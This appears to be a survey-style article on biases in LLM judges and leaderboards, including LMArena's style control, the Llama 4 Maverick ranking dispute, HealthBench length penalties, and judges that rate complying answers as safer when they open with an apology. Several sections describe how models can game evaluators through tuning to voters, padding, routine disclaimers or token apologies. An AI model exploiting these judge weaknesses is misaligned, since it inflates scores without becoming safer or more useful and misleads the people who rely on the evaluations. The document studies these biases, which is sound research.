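Emoji made almost no difference once the regression took tone into account. Cheerful answers did better than neutral ones, but tone had a much smaller effect than length, whose coefficient had barely changed since August 2024. LMArena (2025), which released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, reported that the coefficients stayed "fairly stable" over that period.

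Tone looks more important in simple win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't control for which models wrote the answers or how long they were, which may explain part of the advantage. However, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that many of these very negative answers went to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them and preferred harsher insults to milder ones.

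One of LMArena's examples of a negative tone shows how hard it is to separate tone from quality. A user asks how many sisters Sally has if she is a girl with three brothers who each have two sisters. The chatbot tells the user they didn't need to mention that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when the right answer is one. A voter who rejected this answer may have disliked the lecture or noticed the mistake, but the regression would count the loss against the negative tone either way.

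Adding tone and emoji to the regression raised Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in the ranking. It lowered xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was already the subject of a dispute.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released Maverick in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", enough for second place. But Meta released a different version to the public, and testers soon reported that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than its rank suggested.

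LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version to the site.

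| Version | Style control | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | No | 2 |
| Experimental | Yes | 5 |
| Public | Not specified | 32 |

Style control moved the tuned version down three places, while the public version, on 12 April, ranked 30 places below the tuned version's original position. If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, style control should have moved the tuned version down much further.

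Several factors could explain the rest of the gap. One is tone, which the first style terms did not cover. The experimental model fell further when LMArena added it. The experimental version may also have been better at conversation in ways that deserved votes. Technical faults may have held back the public version, at least at first. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, blamed the uneven quality users reported on software that still needed adjusting, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions. The Decoder also noted that score differences between models were often marginal, so a gap of 27 places looks larger than it is.

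Still, the episode shows that correcting for a few countable features does not cancel out the advantage a developer gains by tuning a model to please voters. The same problem could arise with an LLM judge. A developer who trains a model on a judge's verdicts need not know which features affect them, because training can reinforce any feature the judge rewards, including those no one has controlled for.

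Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena will rank a model before its release only if the developer confirms in writing that the public version will be identical. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see how each did with voters, so they can choose the one people like best, as long as they release that one.

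### Style control in late 2026

Arena's text ranking appears to use style control by default in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded that the ranking of models that search the web would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style had different effects there and needed more study. This exception implies that style control was the default elsewhere, and the changelog records no reversal up to 26 October 2026.

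Readers can still compare rankings with and without style control, because the full ranking history Arena released in 2026 includes both versions for text, images, search and documents. The software behind the rankings, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, is also public and includes the version of the Bradley-Terry model that controls for style.

Arena now uses the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias before counting the votes. Human voters can therefore favour one position, as GPT-4 did in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

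### Length, quality and refusals

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational. It did not lengthen answers to see whether the votes changed, as researchers do when they test LLM judges with padded answers. For this reason, LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting.

The regression gives each model its own strength term, so if a strong model writes long answers, its wins do not automatically count as evidence that voters like length. The length coefficient comes mostly from differences between battles, such as whether model A does better against model B on the questions where A writes more.

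But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones, in which case style control removes credit that the model has earned, as AlpacaEval's correction can. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. The coefficient of 0.249 therefore doesn't strictly measure verbosity bias, because some of the preference for longer answers may be justified.

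Refusals could distort the coefficient in a similar way. They are usually short, so if people vote against them because they contain no answer, the regression may attribute part of these losses to length. Style control would then make the corrected score too high for a model that lost votes by refusing. LMSYS named "common words associated with refusal" as a feature that researchers could add to the regression, but it controlled only for length and formatting, and the 2025 extension added only emoji and tone.

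Disclaimers add words, so if voters find a warning useful, Arena's length term may count some of that benefit as an effect of length. Short hedges add too few words for the length term to capture their effect, as in AlpacaEval, and Arena's tone categories do not distinguish confident answers from uncertain ones.

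## Three audits from 2026 that disagree about verbosity bias

The AlpacaEval and Arena regressions estimate the effect of length from existing verdicts. Three audits from 2026 tested LLM judges for verbosity bias more directly, and their results seem to contradict each other. An April audit found that three of five judges preferred padded answers. In June, *Reliability without Validity* reported almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges. In November, Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually preferred the longer of two news summaries.

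| | April | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 5 | 21 | 4 |
| Answers compared | An answer and an expanded or shortened version of it | Different chatbots' answers to MT-Bench questions | Different models' summaries of news articles |
| Measure | Net preference for the longer answer, from −1 to +1 | Correlation between length difference and verdict | Longer summary's share of decided pairs |
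| Result | −0.12 to +0.44 | Below 0.011 for every judge | About 74%, or 57% with length controlled |

All five judges in the April audit were also among the 21 in the June audit, so the choice of judges does not explain why the two audits disagree.

### April: padded and truncated answers

The April audit tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and then an expanded version averaging 178. The expansion was meant to add only filler, so the right verdict was a tie.

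Another 25 pairs each paired a thorough answer, averaging about 485 words, with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The longer answer is better in these pairs because the cut removes content.

| Judge | Net preference for the longer answer (expanded pairs) | Chose the complete answer (truncated pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
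| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Scores in the middle column range from −1, for a judge that always chose the shorter answer, to +1, for one that always chose the longer. With only 50 pairs, a judge that chose at random would score between −0.28 and +0.28 in 95% of tests. Only Llama and Gemini Pro scored clearly outside that range. Claude's slight preference for shorter answers could easily be due to chance.

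The truncated pairs show that none of the judges simply prefers short answers. They don't test whether a judge rewards length for its own sake, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get every pair right.

Another flaw is that in 16 of the 50 expanded pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. An earlier version of the audit reported negative scores for all five judges, from −0.20 for Llama to −0.76 for Claude, and concluded that they all preferred concise answers. The revised version credits each verdict to whichever answer is actually longer, and three of the scores became positive, so the 16 faulty pairs seem to affect the result substantially. They are also poor tests of padding, because the longer answer is the unpadded original.

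In the same audit, formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges almost always chose an answer with headers and bullet points over the same content in plain prose. Two human readers judged 30 of these pairs and chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

### June: correlations close to zero

The judges in the June study compared unedited answers that different chatbots had given to MT-Bench questions. There were 2,391 comparisons in all, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. For each judge, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. A correlation of 1 would mean the verdict rises in step with the length difference, and 0 would mean length does not help predict the verdict.

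GPT-4o-mini had the highest value, 0.0103, and all but three judges were below 0.005. Even at 0.0103, the length difference explains only about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for length in April, scored 0.0011.

*Reliability without Validity* interprets this as progress, because studies from 2023 found much larger effects. But the values are suspiciously low. Longer answers often contain more, so even an unbiased judge should favour them somewhat. The values are also smaller than the correlation of 0.01 or 0.02 that two unrelated quantities typically show by chance in a sample of this size.

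One possible explanation is that the results from the two answer orders cancelled out. When the answers swap places, the calculation has to reverse both the length difference and the verdict. If it reversed only one of them, a steady preference for length would count as positive in one order and negative in the other, so the total would be close to zero. The paper's definition of the measure does not rule out this error.

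The paper warns against generalising its result to other prompts or tasks. It used one pairwise prompt and one measure of length bias, and it switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that some judges normally do before answering. It still recommends that people who validate judges with standard pairwise prompts stop giving verbosity bias a prominent place, but the other two audits make this advice look premature.

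### November: news summaries before and after length control

Zarei and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges. In their main prompt, they gave the judge the article with two summaries and asked which summary it preferred. They did not allow ties, list criteria or mention length. On the first drafts, the correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25, at least 20 times as high as any value in the June study.

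Much of this preference may have been justified. The summarising models were told to aim for a tenth of the article's length, but many drafts were far too short. Only 7% of the drafts by one model, GLM-4.5-Air, came within 10% of the target, and its median draft was 23% of the intended length. A summary that short must leave out most of what a full-length one can include, so a judge that prefers the longer one is often right.

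To control length, a program counted the words in each draft and returned it for revision, with the count and the target, until it was within 10% of the target. All but four of the 800 summaries met that limit. The longer summary then won 54.7% to 59.1% of the time, depending on the judge, and the correlation fell to 0.16.

The remaining gap of about one word is probably too small for length to explain this preference. The slightly longer summaries may have covered a little more, or may have come more often from a model whose summaries were better for other reasons. The rewriting could also have changed the content, because the program checked only the word count.

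When length was controlled, the order of the summaries became a bigger problem. Swapping them reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to prefer the summary printed next to the article. This preference is clearly an error, because the order cannot change which summary is better. A preference for the longer summary is harder to assess, and the study had no human verdicts to compare it with.

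### Why the results differ

Suppose that a user asks how to keep apple slices from going brown, and two chatbots answer:

- Short: "Put the slices in cold water with a little lemon juice. The acid slows the browning."
- Long: "Put the slices in cold water with a little lemon juice. The acid slows the browning. Drain them after five minutes and keep them in a sealed box in the fridge."

The long answer has 31 words and the short one 16. Say that a judge prefers the long one.

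In a study of natural answers, like those from June and November, this verdict counts as evidence of a preference for length. In a truncation test it counts as correct, because the short answer is the long one without its last sentence, which contains useful advice. A padding test could not use this pair, because it needs a long answer whose last sentence adds nothing, such as "Lemon juice in the water is a good way to keep apples from going brown." With that ending, the long answer would still have 31 words, but the same judge might well prefer the short one.

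A judge can therefore choose the longer answer in most natural pairs, pass every truncation test and still prefer unpadded answers. Natural pairs show how often longer answers win, but they can't show whether length is the reason, because the answers also differ in content. Only padding tests isolate length, and only if the added words contribute no content.

Human verdicts on the same natural pairs help to separate the two. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) had people and 12 LLM judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the people in 60.2%. Measured as the excess over 50%, the people's preference for longer answers was about two thirds as large as the judges'.

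In verdicts on overall quality, the judges were no more likely than people to choose the longer answer when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, they chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that these pairs differ in content as well as length. Only one person judged each pair, although a second reviewed the verdict.

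The gap between judges and people also depends on the grading criterion. It was 6.5 points when they compared how natural the answers sounded, but only 1.4 points when they compared how well the answers fulfilled the request. The task probably has a similar effect. A summary is good largely because of how much it covers, so its length and quality are closely linked, whereas an answer to a maths question is right or wrong at any length.

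### Countermeasures in the April audit

The April audit also tested nine strategies for making judges more reliable, measuring how much each improved agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The strategies included asking for a verdict with the answers shown in both orders, giving the judge a more carefully calibrated scoring guide, and having it reason step by step before deciding (chain of thought). A "combined" strategy used several measures together and cost more to run.

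A study that makes many comparisons will find some improvements by luck, so the audit applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The table shows the main results, with gains in percentage points.

| Judge | Strategy | Gain in agreement | p-value | Survived correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Combined | 11.5 | < 0.0001 | Yes |
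| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Combined | 7.5 | < 0.0001 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Chain of thought | 7.3 | 0.0009 | Yes, in one of two tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both orders | 4.7 | 0.004 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Combined | 4.5 | 0.011 | No |
| GPT-4o | Both orders | 2.0 | 0.344 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both orders | 0.8 | 0.637 | No |

The result for Claude with chain of thought remained significant after correction in the audit's main regression, but not in a simpler paired test, where its p-value was 0.004. For GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, the audit found no strategy that clearly helped. Gemini Flash with the combined strategy had the highest agreement, 71.0%, at about 0.1 cents per verdict. Claude's best result was 69.5%, at about 1.5 cents per verdict.

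Although the combined strategy improved agreement with people, the net preference for the longer answer in the expanded pairs rose for four of the five judges. GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.28, Claude from −0.12 to +0.14, Gemini Flash from +0.24 to +0.36 and Llama from +0.44 to +0.56. Gemini Pro's fell from +0.40 to +0.32. The audit suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. Agreement may also have risen partly because people preferred longer answers themselves.

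### GPT-4-class judges and their successors

"GPT-4-class" is a loose label for GPT-4 and models of similar ability, and these judges respond differently to padding. GPT-4 rarely favored the answers that Zheng and colleagues padded with repeated lists, and GPT-4o showed no clear preference in the April audit, but Llama 3.3 70B preferred the expanded answers. The general claim that GPT-4-class judges reward length is therefore justified only for natural answers, where the longer one is often better.

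Newer judges seem to mark down padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers used 500 pairs of answers from the benchmark that Ye and colleagues built for their twelve biases. Both answers in a pair reach the correct result, but one explains it more clearly. GPT-4 Turbo padded one of the two, and the researchers counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge saw the same prompt twice.

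Padding the worse answer can reveal a judge that favors padding, because the judge may switch to that answer. A judge that penalizes padding will stick with the better answer and appear unbiased, or even unusually accurate. Its bias can be detected only by padding the better answer. The original benchmark padded only the worse answer, so it could detect a bias toward padding but not a bias against it. Lukassen and colleagues tested for both biases.

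GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge in the experiment, rewarded padding, but the 2026 judges penalized it. Although the prompt told the judges to ignore length, all five met the experiment's threshold for bias when the better answer was padded. That threshold requires strong evidence that padding changes at least 5 in 100 verdicts beyond chance. Some of these changes may be justified, because the better answer was better mainly in its clarity, which padding can reduce.

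If safety training only made a model's answers wordier, these newer judges would be more likely to penalize those answers than reward them in a comparison of general quality. This does not show how the judges would treat a longer answer that also contains a warning, or how they would grade either answer for harmlessness.

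## Health benchmarks that subtract points for length

Most of the judges discussed so far compared whole answers. On many health benchmarks, the judge instead checks each answer against a list of criteria. Longer answers can score higher even if the judge has no preference for length, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Some criteria also reward warnings, which matter more in medicine than in travel advice.

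### How HealthBench grades an answer

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. The model under test has to write the next reply in each one. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, explains the grading. Physicians write a rubric for each conversation, which is a list of criteria with points attached. Good content earns positive points and faults earn negative ones. A judge model then decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. The score is

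score = (points earned) / (all positive points available)

The benchmark has more than 48,000 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

In the guide's example, a woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. The rubric has six criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
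| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Advises consulting a healthcare provider about the dose | 4 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 |

These criteria are probably illustrations, not real test items, because some carry a "safety" label, which is not one of the benchmark's categories. But the arithmetic is the same as in the real test.

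The sample answer has all the desired content and neither fault, so it earns 22 of 22 points. It ends by telling the woman to follow her doctor's dosing instructions and not to change the dose without asking. Without that reminder, it would earn 18 points, or 82%. If it also left out the advice on monitoring, it would earn 50%, so half of the score depends on cautionary content. A warning that no criterion mentions would neither raise nor lower the score.

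Covering more points also helps an answer's score. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness and only 8% concern communication quality. About a tenth of the conversations test whether a model recognises emergencies and directs people to care, and about a fifth test how it responds under uncertainty.

If a physician has decided that an answer should contain a warning, the judge is right to give points for it, so a higher mark for the warning is not necessarily judge bias in this system. The total can still favour models that write long answers, even when each verdict is correct.

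### How OpenAI estimates the effect of length

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges that developers can use long answers to raise scores without making a model safer or more useful. The company therefore began reporting length-adjusted scores for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test based on clinicians' requests.

To estimate the effect of length, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and calculated how much the score rose with each extra character. AlpacaEval's regression relies on differences in length that happen to occur, whereas this method varies length deliberately. The adjusted score is

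adjusted score = s − c(L − 2000)

where *s* is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, *L* is the length of the answer in characters, and *c* is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional. On a 100-point scale, that is 1.47 points for every 500 characters. An answer of 2,000 characters, which is roughly 300 words, keeps its score. If a 3,000-character answer earns 60 points, its adjusted score is 57.1. An answer with the same rubric score and only 1,000 characters would rise to 62.9.

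The rate differs widely between versions of the test.

| Test | Points subtracted per 500 characters above 2,000 |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 |

HealthBench Consensus covers only 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agree. OpenAI's recent models score about 95 on it, so longer answers probably can't raise their scores much. The effect of length therefore depends on the rubric as well as the judge.

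On the main HealthBench test, the adjustment changes the order of OpenAI's own models.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.3 Instant's raw score is almost three points lower than GPT-5.1 Instant's. After adjustment for length, the two scores are equal, so on this estimate the apparent decline came entirely from shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 Instant beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 6.9 points before adjustment and 5.5 after, so length accounts for about a fifth of the gain.

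### What the slope measures

OpenAI's system card only outlines the method, but Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar procedure in detail in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their Med Evidence Bench uses rubrics written by physicians in China. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, to interpret the same cases concisely, normally and in detail. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500. Both models scored higher when they wrote more.

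The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's scores on two kinds of case, which gave four slopes between 0.000042 and 0.000079 per character. They used the average, 0.0000575, which is about twice OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional. The two rates are not comparable, though, because the answers were in Chinese and a Chinese character usually conveys more than a Latin letter.

The adjustment had little effect on the ranking of ten models. The order did not change on cases built from real laboratory reports. On simpler, standardized cases, Kimi-K3 rose from fourth to second place, which Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro had held.

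Zhao and colleagues point out that the slope reflects content as well as length, since a more detailed reading of a laboratory report may mention another abnormal result or explain what to do next. So a penalty based on this slope, like AlpacaEval's correction, can remove points that the answer deserved.

### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In HealthBench Professional results from November 2026, the length adjustment reversed the ranking of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models answered without extended reasoning, and GPT-5-mini was the judge.

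| Model | Raw score | Adjusted score | Points subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.94 | 57.76 | 10.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.36 | 59.08 | 3.28 |

The points subtracted reveal how long the answers were. On the 100-point scale each character above 2,000 costs 0.00294 points, so

mean length = 2,000 + (points subtracted) / 0.00294

For Claude Opus 5, this gives an average length of 2,000 + 10.18 / 0.00294, or about 5,460 characters. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives 2,000 + 3.28 / 0.00294, or about 3,120 characters. Claude's answers were therefore about 2,350 characters longer on average, and its length penalty was 6.9 points larger. This turned its raw lead of 5.6 points into a deficit of 1.3 points.

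This reversal depends on the exact rate. At 1.19 points per 500 characters instead of 1.47, the two models would have tied, and at any lower rate Claude would have stayed ahead. OpenAI estimated the rate from its own models, and it may not fit Anthropic's. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's slope on the standardized cases was almost twice Qwen's, a much larger relative difference than that between 1.47 and 1.19.

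The adjusted scores therefore don't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol would give better answers at equal length. To find out, researchers would have to ask Claude for shorter answers and grade those. The raw scores don't show which model is better either, because they don't penalize Claude for answers that a busy clinician might find too long.

### Short answers that leave out required content

A flat penalty subtracts the same amount for every extra character, on the assumption that the shorter of two answers with the same rubric score is better. Developers may respond by cutting text that patients or clinicians need.

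Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report some evidence of this problem in *MDIA*. MDIA is a medical system that their company, TietAI, built from several Google Gemini models. On the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional, its answers of under 2,000 characters averaged 47, compared with 68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. The developers say the short answers scored lower because they left out clinical facts that the rubrics required. The length adjustment could not make up for this, because even an answer of zero length would gain only 5.9 points.

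These figures do not prove that brevity caused the low scores. MDIA may have written short answers mainly to difficult questions, or to requests that it partly refused. A fairer test would compare long and short answers to the same questions.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco came closer to such a test when they told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler and introductions but keep doses, time limits and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as judge. That gain is well within the margin of error, since the score has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

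The gain is also smaller than the 4.7 points that removing 1,594 characters should add by itself. If the reported scores include the length adjustment, as the paper implies, the shorter answers earned about 3.6 fewer points from the rubric itself. Some useful content may therefore have been removed along with the filler, despite the instruction to keep that content. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the paper's results table shows a fall from 67.7 to 65.9, but a footnote describes the same change as a rise.

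Taken literally, the formula also adds points to very short answers. The refusal in the ibuprofen example has 72 characters, so even if it met none of the criteria, it would get 5.7 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.1 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score is only 20.2. A good answer would still score higher than a refusal, but a weak one could score lower. Med Evidence Bench partly prevents this by giving zero to an answer of any length with a safety-critical error, but a short refusal without such an error would still gain points.

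### Needed and needless warnings

A length penalty depends only on the number of characters, so it is the same for a warning that a patient needs and one of the same length that wastes their time. In the ibuprofen example, the disclaimer telling the user to check with a pharmacist adds 83 characters and incurs a penalty of 0.24 points on HealthBench Professional, whether the user is a healthy adult or has a stomach ulcer that makes ibuprofen dangerous. The padded answer's extra sentence, which only repeated the advice, would incur a penalty of 0.35 points.

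Only the rubric can distinguish these cases. In the insulin example, the reminder to consult the doctor is about 110 characters long, which subtracts roughly 0.7 points at HealthBench's rate. The reminder earns 4 of the 22 available points, or 18 on the 100-point scale. The penalty is therefore far too small to discourage a warning that the rubric rewards.

The length penalty may also be too small to discourage needless reminders. Suppose a developer trains a model to add such a reminder to every answer. Each reminder loses 0.7 points for length and earns 18 when the rubric rewards it, so adding it every time raises the average score if the rubric rewards it in more than about 4% of conversations. Real rubrics have more criteria on average, which makes each one worth less, but the threshold would still be low. So a length-adjusted score can rise because a model has started adding routine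 disclaimers, unless the rubrics contain enough criteria that penalise them.

HealthBench Professional seems to penalise misplaced caution, at least when it becomes a refusal. Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave MDIA a safety check that made it refuse or add a warning when a drug was dangerous in a patient's condition, such as loperamide for someone who has diarrhoea with a fever. When the check applied only to texts such as prescriptions and patient leaflets, it raised the score by 2.2 points overall and by 5.0 on cases designed to provoke mistakes. When they extended it to every task, the score fell by 13.8 points, because MDIA began to refuse educational requests that merely mentioned a drug. That trial used only 50 cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

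### Disclaimers in PatientAgentBench

Another benchmark treats excess disclaimers as a fault in their own right. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study published in July, tested ten models as assistants that book appointments, arrange prescriptions and answer questions for simulated patients. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, graded each conversation from 1 to 5 on six scales. They used the same 102 criteria for every conversation, whereas HealthBench has a separate rubric for each.

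One of the scales is conversational quality, which includes brevity and clarity. Shortcomings on this scale include formulaic sympathy, unnecessary lists and "over-generating disclaimers" regardless of context. According to the paper, wordy replies can delay the information a patient needs in an urgent situation.

The clinical safety scale, however, rewards caveats. An assistant that tells a patient to take one drug instead of another can score at most 3 unless it presents this as general information or advises the patient to confirm it with their provider. For a 5, it must also express appropriate uncertainty. If a patient shows signs of a mental health crisis and the assistant doesn't explain how to reach a crisis service, the score is automatically 1. The rubric doesn't require specific wording, so an assistant can meet these criteria without a standard disclaimer.

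The same caveat can therefore raise the safety score and lower the conversational quality score. In the overall score, safety has a weight of 2.0 and conversational quality 0.9, out of a total weight of 8.3. If constant caveats raised safety by one point and lowered conversational quality by one, the overall score would still rise by (2.0 − 0.9) / 8.3, or 0.13 points, and a developer who looked only at that score would miss the drop in conversational quality.

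Wordy answers can still be incautious. Qwen3-Next-80B had the lowest average on both scales, 2.68 for safety and 3.16 for conversational quality. It obscured medical guidance with phrases such as "You've got this", and it told patients to stop or hold off on taking medicines without advising them to check with a provider. GPT-5.5 scored well on both scales, with 4.16 and 4.69, but it was also one of the judges.

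Vatanparvar and colleagues also had clinicians grade a sample of 75 conversations. The LLM judges' safety scores were on average 0.95 points lower than the clinicians'. If cautious wording had generally led the judges to overrate safety, their scores should have been higher than the clinicians'. But the comparison did not separate answers with caveats from answers without them, so the judges could still have a smaller bias in favour of caveats while being stricter overall.

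## Apologies that make unsafe answers look safer to a judge

On a health benchmark, a warning can earn points because a physician put it in the rubric. In many safety tests, the judge has no rubric and only picks the safer of two answers to a risky request. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that most judges rate an answer as safer if it opens with an apology, even when the rest of the answer complies with the request.

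### The answers and the judges

Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts, and five chatbots, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, answered them, which gave 2,303 pairs of answers. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest covered sexually explicit content, toxic language, misinformation and self-harm. Trained annotators decided which answer in each pair was safer. Each pair has three human labels, except those about child sexual abuse, which according to the study's appendix have two, from outside specialists who agreed with each other 97% of the time.

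The 11 judges were models from 2023 or 2024, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Cohere, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant worked. Each judge had to pick the safer answer or declare a tie, without giving reasons.

### Two tests of added wording

In the first test, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself. For the apology test, the copy opened with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and was otherwise identical. One prompt asked for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, a conspiracy theory about aircraft secretly spraying chemicals. The altered answer had the apology first and then all ten tweets. A user would get the same material from either version, so the right verdict was a tie. The result is a net preference, as in the April audit of padded answers, but on a scale from −100 to 100:

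net preference = (% of pairs in which the judge chose the altered copy) − (% in which it chose the original)

A judge that always declares a tie scores 0, and so does one that picks each version equally often.

The second test is closer to how developers use judges. The judge compared answers from two different chatbots, first unaltered and then with the apology added to every answer from one of them. For example, if a chatbot wins 50% of its comparisons without the apologies and 65% with them, its win rate has shifted by 15 points, although only the apologies were added. The researchers altered each chatbot's answers in turn and averaged the two shifts.

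They also tested longer wording in the same two ways. In the table, positive numbers mean that the judge favoured the altered answers.

| Judge | Apology: net preference | Apology: win-rate shift | Longer wording: net preference | Longer wording: win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −14 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | −9 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −12 | −1 |
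| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −22 | −2 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 8 | −1 |

Nine of the 11 judges clearly preferred the apologetic copy in the first test. The apology affected the three OpenAI models most, and GPT-4 models were the usual judges at the time.

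Chance cannot explain shifts of 12 to 15 points. When the researchers repeated identical runs, no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but these changes mostly cancelled out.

Command R showed the opposite effect in both tests, rating answers with an apology as less safe. It also favored answers without a made-up source, by 48 points, so it may penalize any sentence that doesn't fit. A judge could reasonably treat an apology followed by full compliance as a flaw, since the two contradict each other, but not as a difference in safety. The apology had almost no effect on the larger Command R Plus.

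### Why the effect shrinks between real answers

A net preference shows how often a judge chose the apologetic copy, but not how much safer the judge considered it. Even a slight preference for apologies can decide every pair if the two answers are otherwise identical. But if only one answer gives dangerous instructions, the apology has to outweigh that difference, so it will mostly change the verdict in close cases.

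The two scales also differ. If a tie counts as half a win, a net preference of 97 points corresponds to a win rate of 50 + 97/2 = 98.5%, which is 48.5 points above even. Measured this way, the effect on GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 48.5 points to 15, a smaller drop than from 97 to 15.

An apology also cannot help an answer that would have won anyway. If a chatbot wins 50 of 100 comparisons without an apology, a rise of 15 points means that a one-sentence apology turned 15 of its 50 losses (30%) into wins, although the rest of the answer stayed the same.

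For some judges, the first test doesn't predict the second well. Llama 3 8B and Mistral Large had fairly similar net preferences, 48 and 39 points, but the apology moved win rates by 12 points with Llama as judge and by only 1 with Mistral. Smaller judges were usually more sensitive in the second test, except among OpenAI's models, where GPT-4o mini reacted slightly less than the other two.

In the second test, the order of the answers had a larger effect than the apology, up to 29 points with Claude 3 Haiku. Showing each pair in both orders, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they tested the apology, can balance out the effect of order but not the effect of the apology, which is part of the answer.

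### Longer answers did not look safer

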